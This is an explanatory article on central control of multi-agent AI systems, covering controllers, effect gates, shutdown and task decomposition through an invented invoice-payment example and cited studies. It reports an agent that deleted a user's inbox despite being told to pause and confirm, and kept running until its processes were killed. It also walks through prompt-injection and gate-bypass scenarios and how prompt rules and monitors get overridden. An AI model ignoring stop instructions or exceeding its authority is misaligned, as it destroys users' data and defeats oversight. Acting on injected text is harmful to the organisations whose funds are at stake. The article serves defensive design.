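# Central control of multi-agent AI systems: orchestration, delegated authority and emergency shutdown

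## What a controller of AI agents is and what it has to do

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that share a task, pass work to one another and act on outside systems such as databases, mailboxes and bank accounts. Under central control, one program, the controller, assigns the work, holds the agents' permissions and can stop any or all of them.

Multi-agent systems existed before large language models, and *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) compares the older systems with those that run on such models. In the older systems, programmers wrote an agent's beliefs, goals and plans as explicit rules. The behaviour of an agent that runs on a large language model depends on the model's training and the text it receives. Such an agent can handle cases nobody foresaw, but its developers find it much harder to predict what it will do. This unpredictability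 is a large part of the case for an external controller that can restrain the agents.

### How agents come to share a task

An agent is an AI model in a software loop that plans, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, describes how the model and a surrounding program, the harness, divide the work in that loop. The model plans, and the harness turns the model's output into actions, such as opening a file or calling a payment service, and feeds the outcome back to the model for the next round. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits, an agent with an unpaid invoice can open it, find that the order number matches no order, search a second folder and continue until it has a result.

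The harness matters for control because a model on its own cannot make a payment. It can only produce the text of a payment request, and other software determines whether the request goes through.

A system can come to have many agents in several ways. A designer may split a job among specialists. Departments of one company may each install an agent, and the agents then affect one another through shared documents and calendars. Some agents also create further agents for parts of their task, as the Australian Signals Directorate warns in guidance it wrote with cyber security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand. An agent that carries out an assigned subtask is a worker, and an agent that another agent has started is a sub-agent. A system's topology is the pattern of who may send work or messages to whom. In a hub-and-spoke topology, all work and messages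 pass through a centre, while in a fully connected one any agent may write to any other.

Deliberate coordination of this kind was still rare in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms, without running a survey, and found companies that had multiple agents but few explicit links between them. In customer-facing systems, often only one agent was active at a time. Coding tools were the main exception, since they already start several worker agents in parallel.

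### Controller and orchestrator agent

In many current designs, an orchestrator agent hands out the work. It reads the task, breaks it up and uses a model's judgement to pick the workers. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, place the orchestrator at the hub of a hub-and-spoke topology and point out the weakness of that position. If it splits the task badly or chooses the wrong specialist, the mistake reaches every worker downstream, and the workers generally do not see enough of the whole task to notice.

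A controller is ordinary software with no goals of its own. It follows rules that people wrote beforehand. It waits for each event, looks up the matching rule and carries it out. No AI model chooses the next step, so an auditor can read the rules and work out what the controller will do with a given input.

The literature uses these words inconsistently. Bădică and colleagues describe a "central controller" that may itself be a language-model agent, and Reid and colleagues (2026) count some rule-based automation as having an agentic loop. For an auditor, the useful test is whether a model or a written rule picks the next action, which is narrower than either usage.

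Some products fall on both sides of that line. In a dynamic workflow, a feature of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, the model Claude writes a script that can direct many sub-agents at once, and a separate runtime executes it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, the coordination happens outside the conversation with the model, and the user sees what is about to run and confirms it the first time a workflow triggers. A person can read the script, but a model wrote it only minutes earlier, and a user who confirms it in a hurry has not reviewed it as carefully as a company reviews its payment rules. The runtime does part of a controller's job, but whether the result deserves the same trust depends on who checks the script.

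### The invoice system

The controller's jobs are easier to follow with an invented example, in which a large company uses 20 workers to correct and pay its suppliers' invoices. The figures below are chosen for easy arithmetic, but the setting is ordinary enough, since Reid and colleagues named invoice processing in 2025 as one use of language-model agents.

An agent's authority specifies which actions it may take, on which resources, for how long and up to what limit. An outward effect is a change outside the agent system, such as a payment, an e-mail or a database write. Reading a file or sending a message to another worker is not an outward effect.

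Each worker keeps several invoices open at once and causes, on average, one outward effect every two seconds. Twenty workers therefore cause 10 outward effects a second, or 600 a minute. Three new invoices arrive every second, and about one in three needs a letter to the supplier.

| Part | Number | Task | Outward effects within its authority | Effects per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | 1 | Assigns work, holds permissions, suspends and stops agents | None of its own | 0 |
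| Readers | 6 | Extract supplier, items and amount from each invoice | Create the invoice's entry in the accounts ledger | 3 |
| Matchers | 6 | Compare the invoice with the order and the delivery | Correct the amount in that entry | 3 |
| Correspondents | 2 | Settle differences with suppliers | Send e-mail to the supplier's address on file | 1 |
| Payers | 6 | Pay invoices that are ready | Pay up to $2,000 per invoice to the account on file | 3 |
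| Sub-agents | Varies | Help the worker that started them | At most those of that worker | Included above |

Any worker may start sub-agents, as a reader agent might to process a 60-page attachment. All workers may read the ledger and the order files. Any action that affects something outside the system must pass the effect gate, a checkpoint outside the agents that the next section describes.

The split of permissions follows a warning from the Australian Signals Directorate. Its guidance describes a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, e-mail and contracts, whose permissions nobody reviews after the first day. An attacker who compromises one low-risk tool that the agent uses gains all the agent's permissions, including those to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed each action. The guidance recommends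 clearly separated roles, such as Orchestrator, Reader and Actuator. In the invoice system, this separation limits the damage from a compromised reader, which cannot pay anyone but can still enter a false amount that a payer later acts on.

The same guidance advises organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Paying suppliers hardly fits that description, so a company that builds the system anyway is relying on its controls to offset the extra risk.

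### One invoice from arrival to payment

A stationery supplier e-mails an invoice for 40 boxes of paper at $31 each, $1,240 in all. The company had ordered and received 30.

The controller first divides the task according to its rules. For an ordinary invoice, the subtasks are reading, matching and paying, plus correspondence if the matching finds a difference. The controller then assigns the reading to a reader with spare capacity. Before the reader can act, the controller must also authorise it to open this invoice and create one ledger entry. This permission lasts until the subtask ends. Assigning and authorising are separate acts, and a worker that has a subtask but no authority can plan but not change anything. A worker can still do harm after its subtask ends if it keeps its authority.

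The reader enters $1,240. A matcher finds that ten boxes are missing, corrects the amount to $930 and reports a difference. Following its rule for differences, the controller opens the correspondence subtask, and a correspondent writes to the supplier. Throughout, the controller records which worker holds which subtask, which sub-agents exist, what each agent has asked to do and how long each step is taking.

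A reply arrives that accepts $930 and gives a new bank account. The payer that picks up the case requests a payment to the new account. The controller compares this account with the one on file, finds that they differ, and follows its rule for that event, which is to suspend. It freezes the payer's authority on this invoice, saves the state of the case, and passes the case to a clerk. Work may or may not resume after a suspension. The clerk telephones the supplier, who has never heard of the new account because the reply came from someone who had got into the supplier's mailbox.

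The controller now also has to stop agents. The correspondent and the payer have both read text from a fraudster, which may contain instructions meant for them, an attack known as prompt injection. When the clerk gives the order, the controller shuts down both agents and any sub-agents they started, and cancels their permissions. A new payer takes over the case and pays $930 to the account on file. The controller then checks that no agent still has authority over the invoice and marks the invoice as finished.

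Processing the invoice took four outward effects: two ledger writes, one e-mail and one payment. Most invoices need only three. The agents did the reading, comparing and writing, which fixed rules handle poorly, while the controller only looked up rules and compared values. In this case it did not have to judge whether the supplier's reply sounded genuine, which it could not have done.

### Telling an agent to stop, removing its ability to act, undoing its actions

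People who say "stop the agent" may mean sending the model an instruction, taking away the agent's means of acting, or repairing any damage it has done in the outside world. A case from February 2026 shows how much these operations can differ.

Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, ran an agent built with the open-source framework OpenClaw on a small computer at home. The workflow had run for weeks on a test inbox. Goldman (2026) reported that the agent then deleted her entire inbox, although she had told it to pause and ask for confirmation first. Yue wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the machine. International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her later message to the agent, in which she said it continued until she "killed all the processes on the host". The AI-generated summary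 in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) instead gives the loss as hundreds of e-mails. The accounts all go back to Yue's own posts and agree on the sequence of events.

Yue's instructions were text for the model, and such text influences what a model does next but doesn't guarantee it. Reid and colleagues describe how agents lose track of earlier instructions as an interaction grows long. Even when every agent obeys, stopping takes time. If each of the 20 workers in the invoice system finishes its current action before it reads a stop message, 20 more outward effects follow.

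Killing the processes worked because it did not depend on the model's output. Withdrawing a password or a payment permission has the same advantage if software checks the permission before each action. If the software checks only at the start of a task, a worker can finish the task after its permission has been withdrawn. Either method also has to reach everything that can act. If Yue's agent had started a sub-agent on another computer, killing the processes on the first computer would have left the sub-agent running.

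None of this undoes actions the agents have already taken, such as deleting an e-mail. Suppose the invoice system goes wrong and 30 seconds pass before the controller cuts off all authority. By then the workers have caused 300 outward effects: 180 ledger writes, 30 e-mails and 90 payments worth up to $180,000. The company can restore the ledger from its own records. It can send corrections to the e-mails, but the suppliers may already have read the originals. The payments have left the company, so it needs banks and suppliers to help recover them. Reid and colleagues make the general point that once an action crosses an organisational boundary, the sender cannot reverse it alone, and recourse moves only as fast as people or legal processes do.

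A designer therefore has to provide for each operation separately. An instruction to stop is still useful, because an agent that complies can close its files and report any unfinished work, but it should never be the only way to stop an agent.

### Who governs the agents

A controller can withdraw only the authority it holds, so central control depends on who owns the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can change or stop any of them on its own. Under federated governance, several organisations bring agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, and accept common rules, but each governs only its own agents and cannot directly change or stop the others'. In open environments, agents interact on public infrastructure with no central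 authority, and common standards bind only those who adopt them.

The design sections that follow assume singular governance. A company that rents its models from an AI vendor can still meet this assumption, because the paper treats the company and the vendor as jointly deploying one agent.

Singular governance is also easier to lose than it may sound. Reid and colleagues write that an organisation generally enters a more open setting by choosing to deploy there, but they add a caution that applies directly to the invoice system. If a supplier uses its own agent to answer the company's e-mail, the system gains an agent that the company does not govern. This happens without any change to the company's design, and the text of a reply may not show whether a person wrote it. The invoice system therefore has singular governance only if people answer e-mail for the suppliers. Where agents do, the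 company controls only its own side of the correspondence, a problem for the section on the limits of central control.

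## Choosing between a program and a model as the controller

A company that governs all of its agents must still decide what picks the next step. A fixed program can call the agents at points that programmers chose in advance. A program can also ask a model to plan each task, check the plan against written rules and execute it. Or an orchestrator agent can choose each step as the work proceeds. In all three designs, ordinary code can hold the permissions and the power to stop the agents, so the choice is about planning.

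### How each design picks the next step

The invoice system runs on a fixed program, which suits work whose steps repeat. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to consider whether such a workflow can do the job before they build an autonomous agent. Before the first invoice arrives, an auditor can read the program to check whether a payer could receive a case that no matcher has handled, whether any loop lacks an exit, and which events have no rule, but not whether a reader will mistake $1,240 for $12,400. Programmers must spend time writing the program, and a clerk must handle cases that fit no rule.

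Programmers don't have to write every line themselves. *Compiled AI* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes the workflow once, and the code must pass checks for security, syntax, execution and accuracy before deployment. After deployment, no model chooses the next step. Claude Code's dynamic workflows also run on scripts that a model wrote, but a company can justify a much more thorough check when it checks code once and then runs it thousands of times.

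A checked plan suits tasks that vary. Suppose a supplier sends one credit note that covers parts of five invoices, a case for which the fixed program has no rule. A model proposes to read the note, match it against five orders and correct five ledger entries. Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Kaer*, show what code can check at this point. A plan in their system is an ordered list of subtasks, and the code accepts it only if it meets four conditions:

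- each agent offers the capabilities that the plan assigns to it;
- the user has allowed those capabilities for this task;
- each output goes only to agents that may receive it;
- a later subtask uses every output except the last.

Checking the plan therefore reveals any forbidden steps before anything runs, but it may not reveal missing steps, because a plan that corrects only four of the five entries can still meet all four conditions.

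An orchestrator agent reads each worker's reply, chooses the next worker and writes its instructions. If a supplier answers that the ten missing boxes went to another branch, the orchestrator agent can send a worker to search that branch's delivery records, even though no programmer planned for that answer. Before the run, an auditor can inspect the orchestrator agent's prompt, its list of workers and their permissions, but not the sequence of steps, because the agent chooses them during the run. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (2026) adds that small variations in a model's output can change the execution path, which makes runs hard to repeat and costs hard to predict.

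The running costs also differ. Vendors usually charge by the token, the unit of text a model processes. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026), a paper on automating IT operations, gives 1,000 to 5,000 tokens for a process of fixed steps that calls a model only to interpret or classify something, and 10,000 to 50,000 for one that agents orchestrate. If those figures applied to each of the 259,200 invoices the invoice system handles a day, it would use 0.26 to 1.3 billion tokens a day with fixed steps and 2.6 to 13 billion with agent orchestration. The real gap would be smaller, because the invoice workers do more than classify, and they use tokens under either design.

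### What the orchestrator agent gains and risks

*LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that letting a model run a workflow is a category error. Loops, branches and the decision to finish need a guarantee of correct execution, it says, and a system that samples its output cannot give one, however capable the model. The paper is right that such a system cannot give a guarantee, but a system without one may still finish more tasks than a system with one.

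Mallick and colleagues measured this on 14 simulated office and coding tasks, each with an obstacle that the request did not mention. One task was to report a company's quarterly revenue when the figure appeared only on a web page for investors. They compared three systems. Magentic-One is an orchestrator agent without added defences. ControlValve derives rules from the task before the run and checks the same agent's choices against them. *Kaer* executes checked plans. Each system made 70 ordinary runs per model, and 820 runs in which one malicious worker tried to hijack the planning.

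| Model | System | Tasks completed | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol | Magentic-One | 91.4% | 35.0% |
| | ControlValve | 54.3% | 69.8% |
| | *Kaer* | 64.3% | 92.3% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | Magentic-One | 78.6% | 47.8% |
| | ControlValve | 34.3% | 80.4% |
| | *Kaer* | 65.7% | 88.0% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | Magentic-One | 84.3% | 50.1% |
| | ControlValve | 54.3% | 78.7% |
| | *Kaer* | 41.4% | 79.9% |

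The orchestrator agent completed the most tasks and resisted the fewest attacks on all three models. Much of both results comes from how failed workers report to the planner. In *Kaer*, a worker that fails must choose its reason from a fixed list, and none of its own text reaches the planner. This prevents a malicious worker from inserting instructions into the plan, but it also prevents an honest one from passing on where it found the revenue figure. When the researchers let failed workers report in free text, task completion on gpt-5.6-sol rose from 64.3% to 74.3%, and attack resistance fell from 92.3% to 75.7%.

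These numbers exaggerate the gap for routine work. The researchers designed the tasks so that a plan written in advance would run into problems, which rarely happens with an ordinary invoice. Every attack run also began with a worker already under hostile control, so the figures don't measure how often attacks succeed in daily use. Still, they support the main argument for orchestrator agents, which is that some tasks cannot be planned in advance because the facts that decide the next step only emerge during the work.

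A company can also combine the designs, with a program handling the invoices that fit its rules and an orchestrator agent handling the rest. If one invoice in a hundred fits no rule, the agent would handle about 2,600 cases a day and use at most 130 million tokens. *Progressive Crystallization* proposes extracting fixed workflows from the records of tasks that agents have already solved, so that recurring exceptions eventually get their own rules and the agent handles only cases that are still new.

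### Why permission and stopping can stay in code

Code can decide whether to allow a $930 payment if someone has written down who may pay whom and how much. It compares the payer, amount, account and time with stored records. Deciding whether a supplier's letter explains ten missing boxes requires judgement. Stopping the agents requires even less information than checking a payment, because code can cancel every permission without knowing what they were planning. The orchestrator agent can therefore remain free to plan while a controller decides which of its plans can take effect.

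A written instruction to a model cannot replace this code. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which tested security boundaries in the coding tools Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, explains that a rule in the prompt reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted text it is meant to control. That text can override even a carefully worded rule. A second model that monitors the first has a similar weakness, because it also receives text that the agent can shape.

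### The effect gate

The controller enforces its permissions at the effect gate. The idea of such a checkpoint is much older than language models. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described the reference monitor, a mechanism that decides whether a program may use a resource. The monitor must check every access, be impossible for the programs it governs to alter, and be small enough for people to verify.

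*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes how such a monitor checks an agent's actions. When an agent requests an action *t* while the records are in state *s*, the monitor holds the request and calculates the state that would follow, *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*), where Δ is the rule for how actions change the records. If *s′* breaks the policy, the monitor discards *s′*, blocks the action and returns the reason to the agent. Otherwise the action goes ahead and *s′* becomes the current state.

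For the stationery invoice, the records show $930 owed and nothing paid. A payer asks to send $930 to the account on file. The gate approves the payment because it doesn't exceed the debt and is under the $2,000 limit. Suppose the payer then crashes, and its replacement requests the same payment again. Taken alone, the second request also meets every limit, so a gate that kept no record of earlier payments would let the supplier be paid twice. This gate blocks the request because it would bring the total paid to $1,860, more than the $930 owed.

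The invoice system has four kinds of outward effect, and checking each takes only a few comparisons, so the company can realistically test the whole gate. The gate's code needs protection from the agents, and so do the records it relies on, as far as the work allows. If a correspondent could edit the list of supplier accounts, a fraudster's letter might lead it to add the fraudster's account, and the gate would then approve payments to that account.

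### How one path around the gate defeats it

Complete mediation is harder to achieve than to claim. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gate inside an operating system for agents. The paper's first version claimed that the gate mediated all 123 paths from agents to the system, but the author withdrew the claim after a new count found 59 paths, 43 of them mediated. The location of the checks also matters. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor on an agent's tool calls covers only the actions the agent declares, and places its own monitor where data enters and leaves the computer.

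In the invoice system, a single credential could open such a path. Suppose the gate makes approved payments with the only payment credential the bank has issued, and an engineer has left a copy among the order files, which all 20 workers can read. A reader opens an invoice with hidden instructions, finds the credential and sends a payment request straight to the bank. Nothing compares the account with the one on file or applies the $2,000 limit. Even if the gate handles 36,000 outward effects correctly in an hour, one $400,000 payment that bypasses it would cost as much as 200 payments at the limit.

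The controller cannot stop this by withdrawing the reader's permissions, because the bank still accepts the credential. If the company has the bank cancel the credential, all six payers stop as well. The bank's records would not help find the culprit, since every payment appears under the same name. Reid and colleagues list shared credentials among the reasons organisations cannot trace an agent's action to an accountable person, and note that mature identity standards already offer a remedy. Here the company should give the credential to the gate alone and block every other connection from the workers' machines to the bank.

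### Model control against a simpler adaptive rule

A model could be worth using for planning. Zakerian (2026) tested this in *When Do LLM Agents Help?* with a simulation of self-driving vehicles that send computing tasks to nearby servers. Each of the 60 simulated cases had 200 tasks, 60% of them time-critical, such as detecting an obstacle. A fixed program dispatched the tasks in batches of 40, with critical ones first. Model agents could only change the program's settings, such as how long it put off less urgent tasks. Zakerian compared the agents with a bandit, a simple statistical rule that tries different settings and increasingly favours those that have worked best.

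Under steady load, the fixed program finished 90.2% of critical tasks on time and the bandit finished 90.1%. The model agents did no better. Zakerian then added a surge of 40 urgent tasks halfway through. The fixed program and the bandit both fell to 75.7%, while the model agents reached 76.3%. This gain was statistically significant (p = 0.004) but meant only about one more critical task finished on time in every 190. The best possible schedule would have reached about 83%. When a server failed instead, neither the bandit nor the model agents did significantly better than the fixed program.

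Zakerian credits the gain to the model's judgement, because the bandit had the same powers and did not improve. But frequent intervention may explain part of the gain. The bandit had the powers of only one model agent, the monitor, which could act at most twice in a run of 200 tasks. The gain came from other model agents that acted before every batch, and adding the monitor changed little. A bandit that also acted before every batch would have been a fairer comparison.

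For a controller, the timings matter more than the small gain. Each model call took 3 seconds on average, so Zakerian's program continues with its last settings if no answer arrives. The invoice system makes ten assignments a second. An orchestrator agent that made one such call per assignment would have 30 calls in progress at any moment, and it would make each decision without the results of the other 29. If suspending the payers also took a model call, they could send nine more payments worth up to $18,000 while the controller waited.

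### Checking proposals before execution

Shi, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Control Layer*, tested a gate, a layer of code that checked each action an AI seller proposed and could approve, revise, block or escalate it. The seller negotiated with 50 artificial buyers that tried to push the price below its minimum of $90, obtain unauthorised refunds or extract private payment details. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the share of negotiations with at least one unsafe action fell from 88% to 0%, and the share that ended in a deal without violations rose from 12% to 96%.

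In a separate run, the researchers compared six versions to find out which part of the layer made the difference.

| Version | Violations carried out | Deals without violations | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 94% | 6% | 3.08 |
| Rules in the prompt only | 98% | 2% | 3.04 |
| Check on minimum price only | 42% | 50% | 3.32 |
| Reference monitor that only blocks | 0% | 62% | 8.42 |
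| Full layer without revision | 0% | 60% | 8.54 |
| Full layer | 0% | 94% | 3.08 |

Rules in the prompt did not help, which fits the argument of *Ring-0 by Default*. The layer enforces much the same limits that the test uses to count violations, so the zero violation counts are less impressive than they look. The difference between 62% and 94% is more useful. When a gate only refuses offers, the agent has to find another one itself, and many negotiations run out of rounds. The full layer raised an $85 offer to $90 and kept the negotiation going. Shi and colleagues concede that a buyer who worked out this rule could hold the price at $90 every time, but they did not test such a buyer.

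Neither test is strong evidence about general office or coding work. Zakerian's model agents adjusted a few settings and never had to work out what the task required. Shi and colleagues governed one side of a two-party price negotiation, where a number defines "too low". No such number separates a good software change from a harmful one. A coding agent's permission to run commands can also cover almost anything, from running a harmless test to deleting a database, so a list of permitted actions restricts it far less than it restricts an agent that makes payments.

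### When a permitted action is still wrong

The usual answer to the case for orchestrator agents is to let a model propose any action but have a gate, written in code, decide which actions are carried out. The gate limits harm by blocking forbidden actions, and the model keeps its flexibility, but an allowed action can still be wrong. Suppose the matcher overlooks the ten missing boxes and leaves the ledger entry at $1,240. A payer then requests that amount for the account on file. The request passes every check, and the company overpays by $310, because the gate compared one agent's request with a number that another agent wrote. The company could add a comparison with the delivery records, but only if someone had anticipated this error.

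*Kaer* has the same gap. Its code accepts any output that a worker reports as a success, and most of the attacks that still succeeded exploited this. When Mallick and colleagues added a model that compared each output with the worker's instructions, the system resisted 96.8% of attacks by workers that always reported success, up from 86.6% on gpt-5.6-sol and 87.0% on gpt-5.6-terra. The added model can also make mistakes, but they cannot create new permissions, because the model can only accept an output or send the plan back for repair, and the repaired plan must pass the rules again.

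*Kairos* attributes the difficulty to intent, which nobody can fully specify in advance, so a gate that can only allow or block will refuse some legitimate work or release some attacks. The paper proposes holding an effect and deciding later, when more is known. If the invoice system held each payment for ten minutes, about 1,800 payments worth up to $3.6 million would be waiting at any time, and the company could still cancel them. Few suppliers would notice the delay, but it would work badly in a live negotiation. The gate must also notify the agent when it refuses a held payment, or the agent will carry on as if the supplier had received the money. The delay helps only if someone discovers the mistake within those ten minutes.

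## Dividing the work, choosing the agents and connecting them

The $310 overpayment got through the effect gate because nothing had checked the matcher's figure before the payer used it. A controller can make such a check only between subtasks, so how a company divides the work limits which errors the controller can catch. The steps are much the same whether a model or programmers divide the work.

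### From one task to a graph of subtasks

A designer lists the subtasks and draws a dependency graph, which has an arrow from each subtask to every subtask that needs its result. For the stationery invoice, the graph is a single line of five subtasks: read the invoice, match it, write to the supplier, read the reply, and pay.

The graph for the credit note that covers five invoices has branches. Once a reader has extracted the note, five matchers can compare five orders at the same time, and a last subtask adds up the corrections. If each comparison takes 20 seconds and the addition takes 5, these steps take 105 seconds with one matcher and 25 seconds with five. They would still take 25 seconds with fifty matchers, because the longest path through the graph sets the minimum time.

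Each subtask then needs a specification. An input schema lists the fields the worker receives and their types, and an output schema does the same for its result. A check tests the result, if possible against something the worker did not write. A budget caps the time, tokens or model calls. The specification also carries the subtask's permissions, the subject of the next section. For the stationery invoice it might look like this:

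| Subtask | Input | Output | Check made by code | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Invoice file | Supplier, items, quantities, prices, total | Quantities times prices equal the total | 3 model calls |
| Match it | Ledger entry, order, delivery record | Pairs of matching lines, amount owed | Delivered quantity times agreed price equals the amount | 5 model calls |
| Write to the supplier | List of differences | Draft letter | Amounts and order number agree with the ledger | 3 model calls |
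| Read the reply | Supplier's e-mail | Accepted or not, amount, changed details | Amount agrees with the ledger; changed details go to a clerk | 3 model calls |
| Pay | Ledger entry | Payment request | Effect gate | 2 model calls |

Matching takes judgement because the two companies may name the same goods differently. Once the matcher has paired the lines, code can multiply the 30 boxes in the delivery record by $31 to get $930. This check catches the overlooked boxes but not a wrong pairing. The check on the reply would have sent the fraudster's new account to a clerk before any payer saw it.

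Malformed output is a common kind of failure. A schema lets code detect it at once and ask again, but doesn't prevent it. *MASLab* (2025), a shared codebase for testing multi-agent systems, includes an error analysis of the framework AgentVerse running on a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B. Malformed output caused 57% of its errors on a set of mathematics problems and 53% on a broad knowledge test. The researchers chose this case because it was an outlier, so the shares are not typical.

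Budgets stop workers that would otherwise run indefinitely. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents in production systems, including runaway loops and unlimited retries.

The controller also needs a fallback for when a check fails or the budget runs out. Running the same worker again is cheapest, and it helps if the error came from random variation in the model's output. But Reid and colleagues noted in 2025 that models have consistent weak spots, and a model that cannot read a certain kind of chart will probably misread it on the second attempt too. The next fallback should therefore be a worker on a different base model, and the last should be a clerk.

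### Where to cut the task

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists eleven properties of a task that affect how to delegate it, including its criticality, uncertainty, duration and cost. The most useful for deciding how to divide the work are verifiability (how easily someone can confirm the result) and reversibility (how far someone can undo the effects).

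They propose "contract-first decomposition", under which a delegator hands over a subtask only if someone can verify its outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the subtask until the available tests can verify each piece. For example, "Settle this dispute with the supplier" has no obvious test, but the subtasks in the table do. Those tests don't measure whether the letter is polite.

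A task should be divided just before any irreversible action. In one of the paper's examples, drafting an e-mail is reversible but sending it is not. If a correspondent wrote and sent the letter in one subtask, the controller could not compare the amounts before the supplier read them. Matching and paying should be separate subtasks for the same reason.

*WybeCoder* (2026), a system that generates and verifies programs, gives some evidence that smaller goals help when software can check the result. Its developers measured how many model calls one attempt could use before it was better to start a second, independent attempt. The limit was about 22 calls for agents working in sequence and about 1,200 for a version that split the work into subgoals.

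Splitting a task also has drawbacks, because every handoff can lose information and the controller has to specify, assign and check one more subtask. Tomašev and colleagues accept that short, routine and unimportant tasks fall below a "complexity floor", where the overhead of delegation outweighs the task's value. Splitting also doesn't make the work more accurate by itself. If a step that succeeds 95% of the time becomes two steps that each succeed 97.5% of the time, the chance that both succeed is still about 95%. The benefit has to come from better checks, parallel work or narrower permissions.

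### How errors accumulate along a chain

Suppose each of the five subtasks succeeds 95% of the time, and the invoice comes out right only if all five succeed. The chance of that is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. One invoice in three needs a letter, so of the 86,400 such cases a day, about 19,500 would go wrong.

Now suppose a check after each step catches and corrects 80% of the errors. Each step then fails 1% of the time instead of 5%, and the chain succeeds with probability 0.99⁵, or about 95%. About 4,200 cases a day would still go wrong. In general, if each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *s* and the checks correct a share *d* of the errors, the chain succeeds with probability (1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*))ⁿ.

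Checks can also introduce errors. If each check makes 1% of the correct results wrong while still fixing 80% of the wrong ones, the chain's success rate falls from 95% to about 91%.

Adding workers does not change this arithmetic if each worker has a different subtask. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) contrasts a tree of agents, in which every branch has to succeed, with an unreliable electronic circuit, in which several copies of a component do the same job and can outvote a faulty one. For the same redundancy, the invoice system would need several readers to extract data from the same invoice and compare their results.

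The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so that success at one step doesn't change the probability of success at the next. But if all the workers run on the same base model, they may fail on the same invoices, such as those with faint print. In the extreme case, the same 5% of invoices fail at all five steps, and the other 95% go through correctly without any checks. The figure of 77% may therefore be too low.

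It also assumes that a check catches 80% of errors whatever their cause. A checking agent on the same base model as the worker is likely to miss the worker's mistakes. If it catches only 20% of them, the chain's success rate is about 82% instead of 95%. This shared vulnerability, which Reid and colleagues call monoculture collapse, is the main reason to check results with code, with a different model or against records that no agent wrote.

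### What studies of failures found

Several papers rely on a catalogue by Cemri and colleagues (2025), who collected traces (step-by-step records of runs) and classified the failures in them. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* reports 150 expert-annotated traces and 1,600 more that the researchers released. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) says the traces come from seven frameworks and show 14 kinds of failure.

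*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* breaks down the failures in an edition with more than 200 traces by cause. Poor specification, such as an ambiguous prompt or role, accounted for 41.8% of failures, misalignment between agents for 36.9% and missing or inadequate verification for 21.3%. These figures suggest that schemas and checks address real problems, since more than a third of the failures arose between agents, but they do not show how often the systems failed.

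Cemri and colleagues doubted that better base models would be enough to prevent the failures they catalogued. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that, in an earlier edition of their work, they tried clearer role definitions and different orchestration and found these insufficient too. But we can't tell from a catalogue of past failures how many would disappear with a stronger model, and models have changed a great deal since 2025.

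In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) tested whether structured handoffs stop errors from travelling down a chain of agents. A planner proposed an answer, an executor saw that answer and solved the problem, and a critic reviewed the result. In the plain version, each agent passed its answer on. In the structured version, the pipeline validated each output, passed it on in a consistent format and recorded which agent had changed what. The test used 673 multiple-choice questions and eight combinations of three models. The table shows the share of correct answers when one model filled all three roles, first with plain and then with structured handoffs.

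| Questions | Three GPT-4o agents | Three Claude agents | Three Gemini 2.5 Pro agents | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General exams | 57.4% → 77.2% | 89.0% → 89.7% | 91.6% → 93.5% | 92.4% |
| Programming | 73.2% → 89.0% | 61.4% → 97.6% | 99.2% → 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Logic | 71.5% → 71.4% | 79.6% → 79.5% | 81.3% → 85.2% | 84.5% |

Structure helped most where the plain pipeline was weak, and on logic questions it made no difference for two of the three models. A company with access to the strongest model would have gained at most about one percentage point from running it three times. Structured pipelines cost two to three times as much as single models and took eight to ten times as long.

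Barrak concludes that the planner matters more than the other agents because most unrepaired errors began there. On the exam questions, Gemini introduced errors in 7.4% of its cases as planner and GPT-4o in 40.5%. The scoring rule exaggerates the planner's role. If a question is so hard that all three agents get it wrong, the rule counts the error as the planner's because the planner answered first. Barrak's planner proposed an answer and never divided a task, so the figures are also weak evidence of how well models divide work.

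The study also measured how often each model repaired an earlier mistake. As executor, Claude did so at a rate of 10.0% and Gemini at 1.3%, and Barrak takes this as a reason to use Claude in that role. But Claude sometimes worked after GPT-4o, the weakest planner, while Gemini as executor never did. Gemini had fewer mistakes to repair, so the rates do not show which model is better at correcting mistakes.

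### Matching subtasks to agents

To assign a subtask, the controller consults a registry that lists the agents and what each can do. In *Kaer*, the system that executes checked plans, an entry records an agent's capabilities, the tools and models behind each one, and the other agents that may receive its output. Tomašev and colleagues also mention past activity, completion rates and current availability.

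An entry should record test results, because a developer's description may be optimistic. If an invoice-reading agent processes 60 test invoices without a mistake, the company can be about 95% confident that its error rate on invoices of that kind is below 5%, because an agent with a 5% error rate would pass such a test only about one time in twenty (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046).

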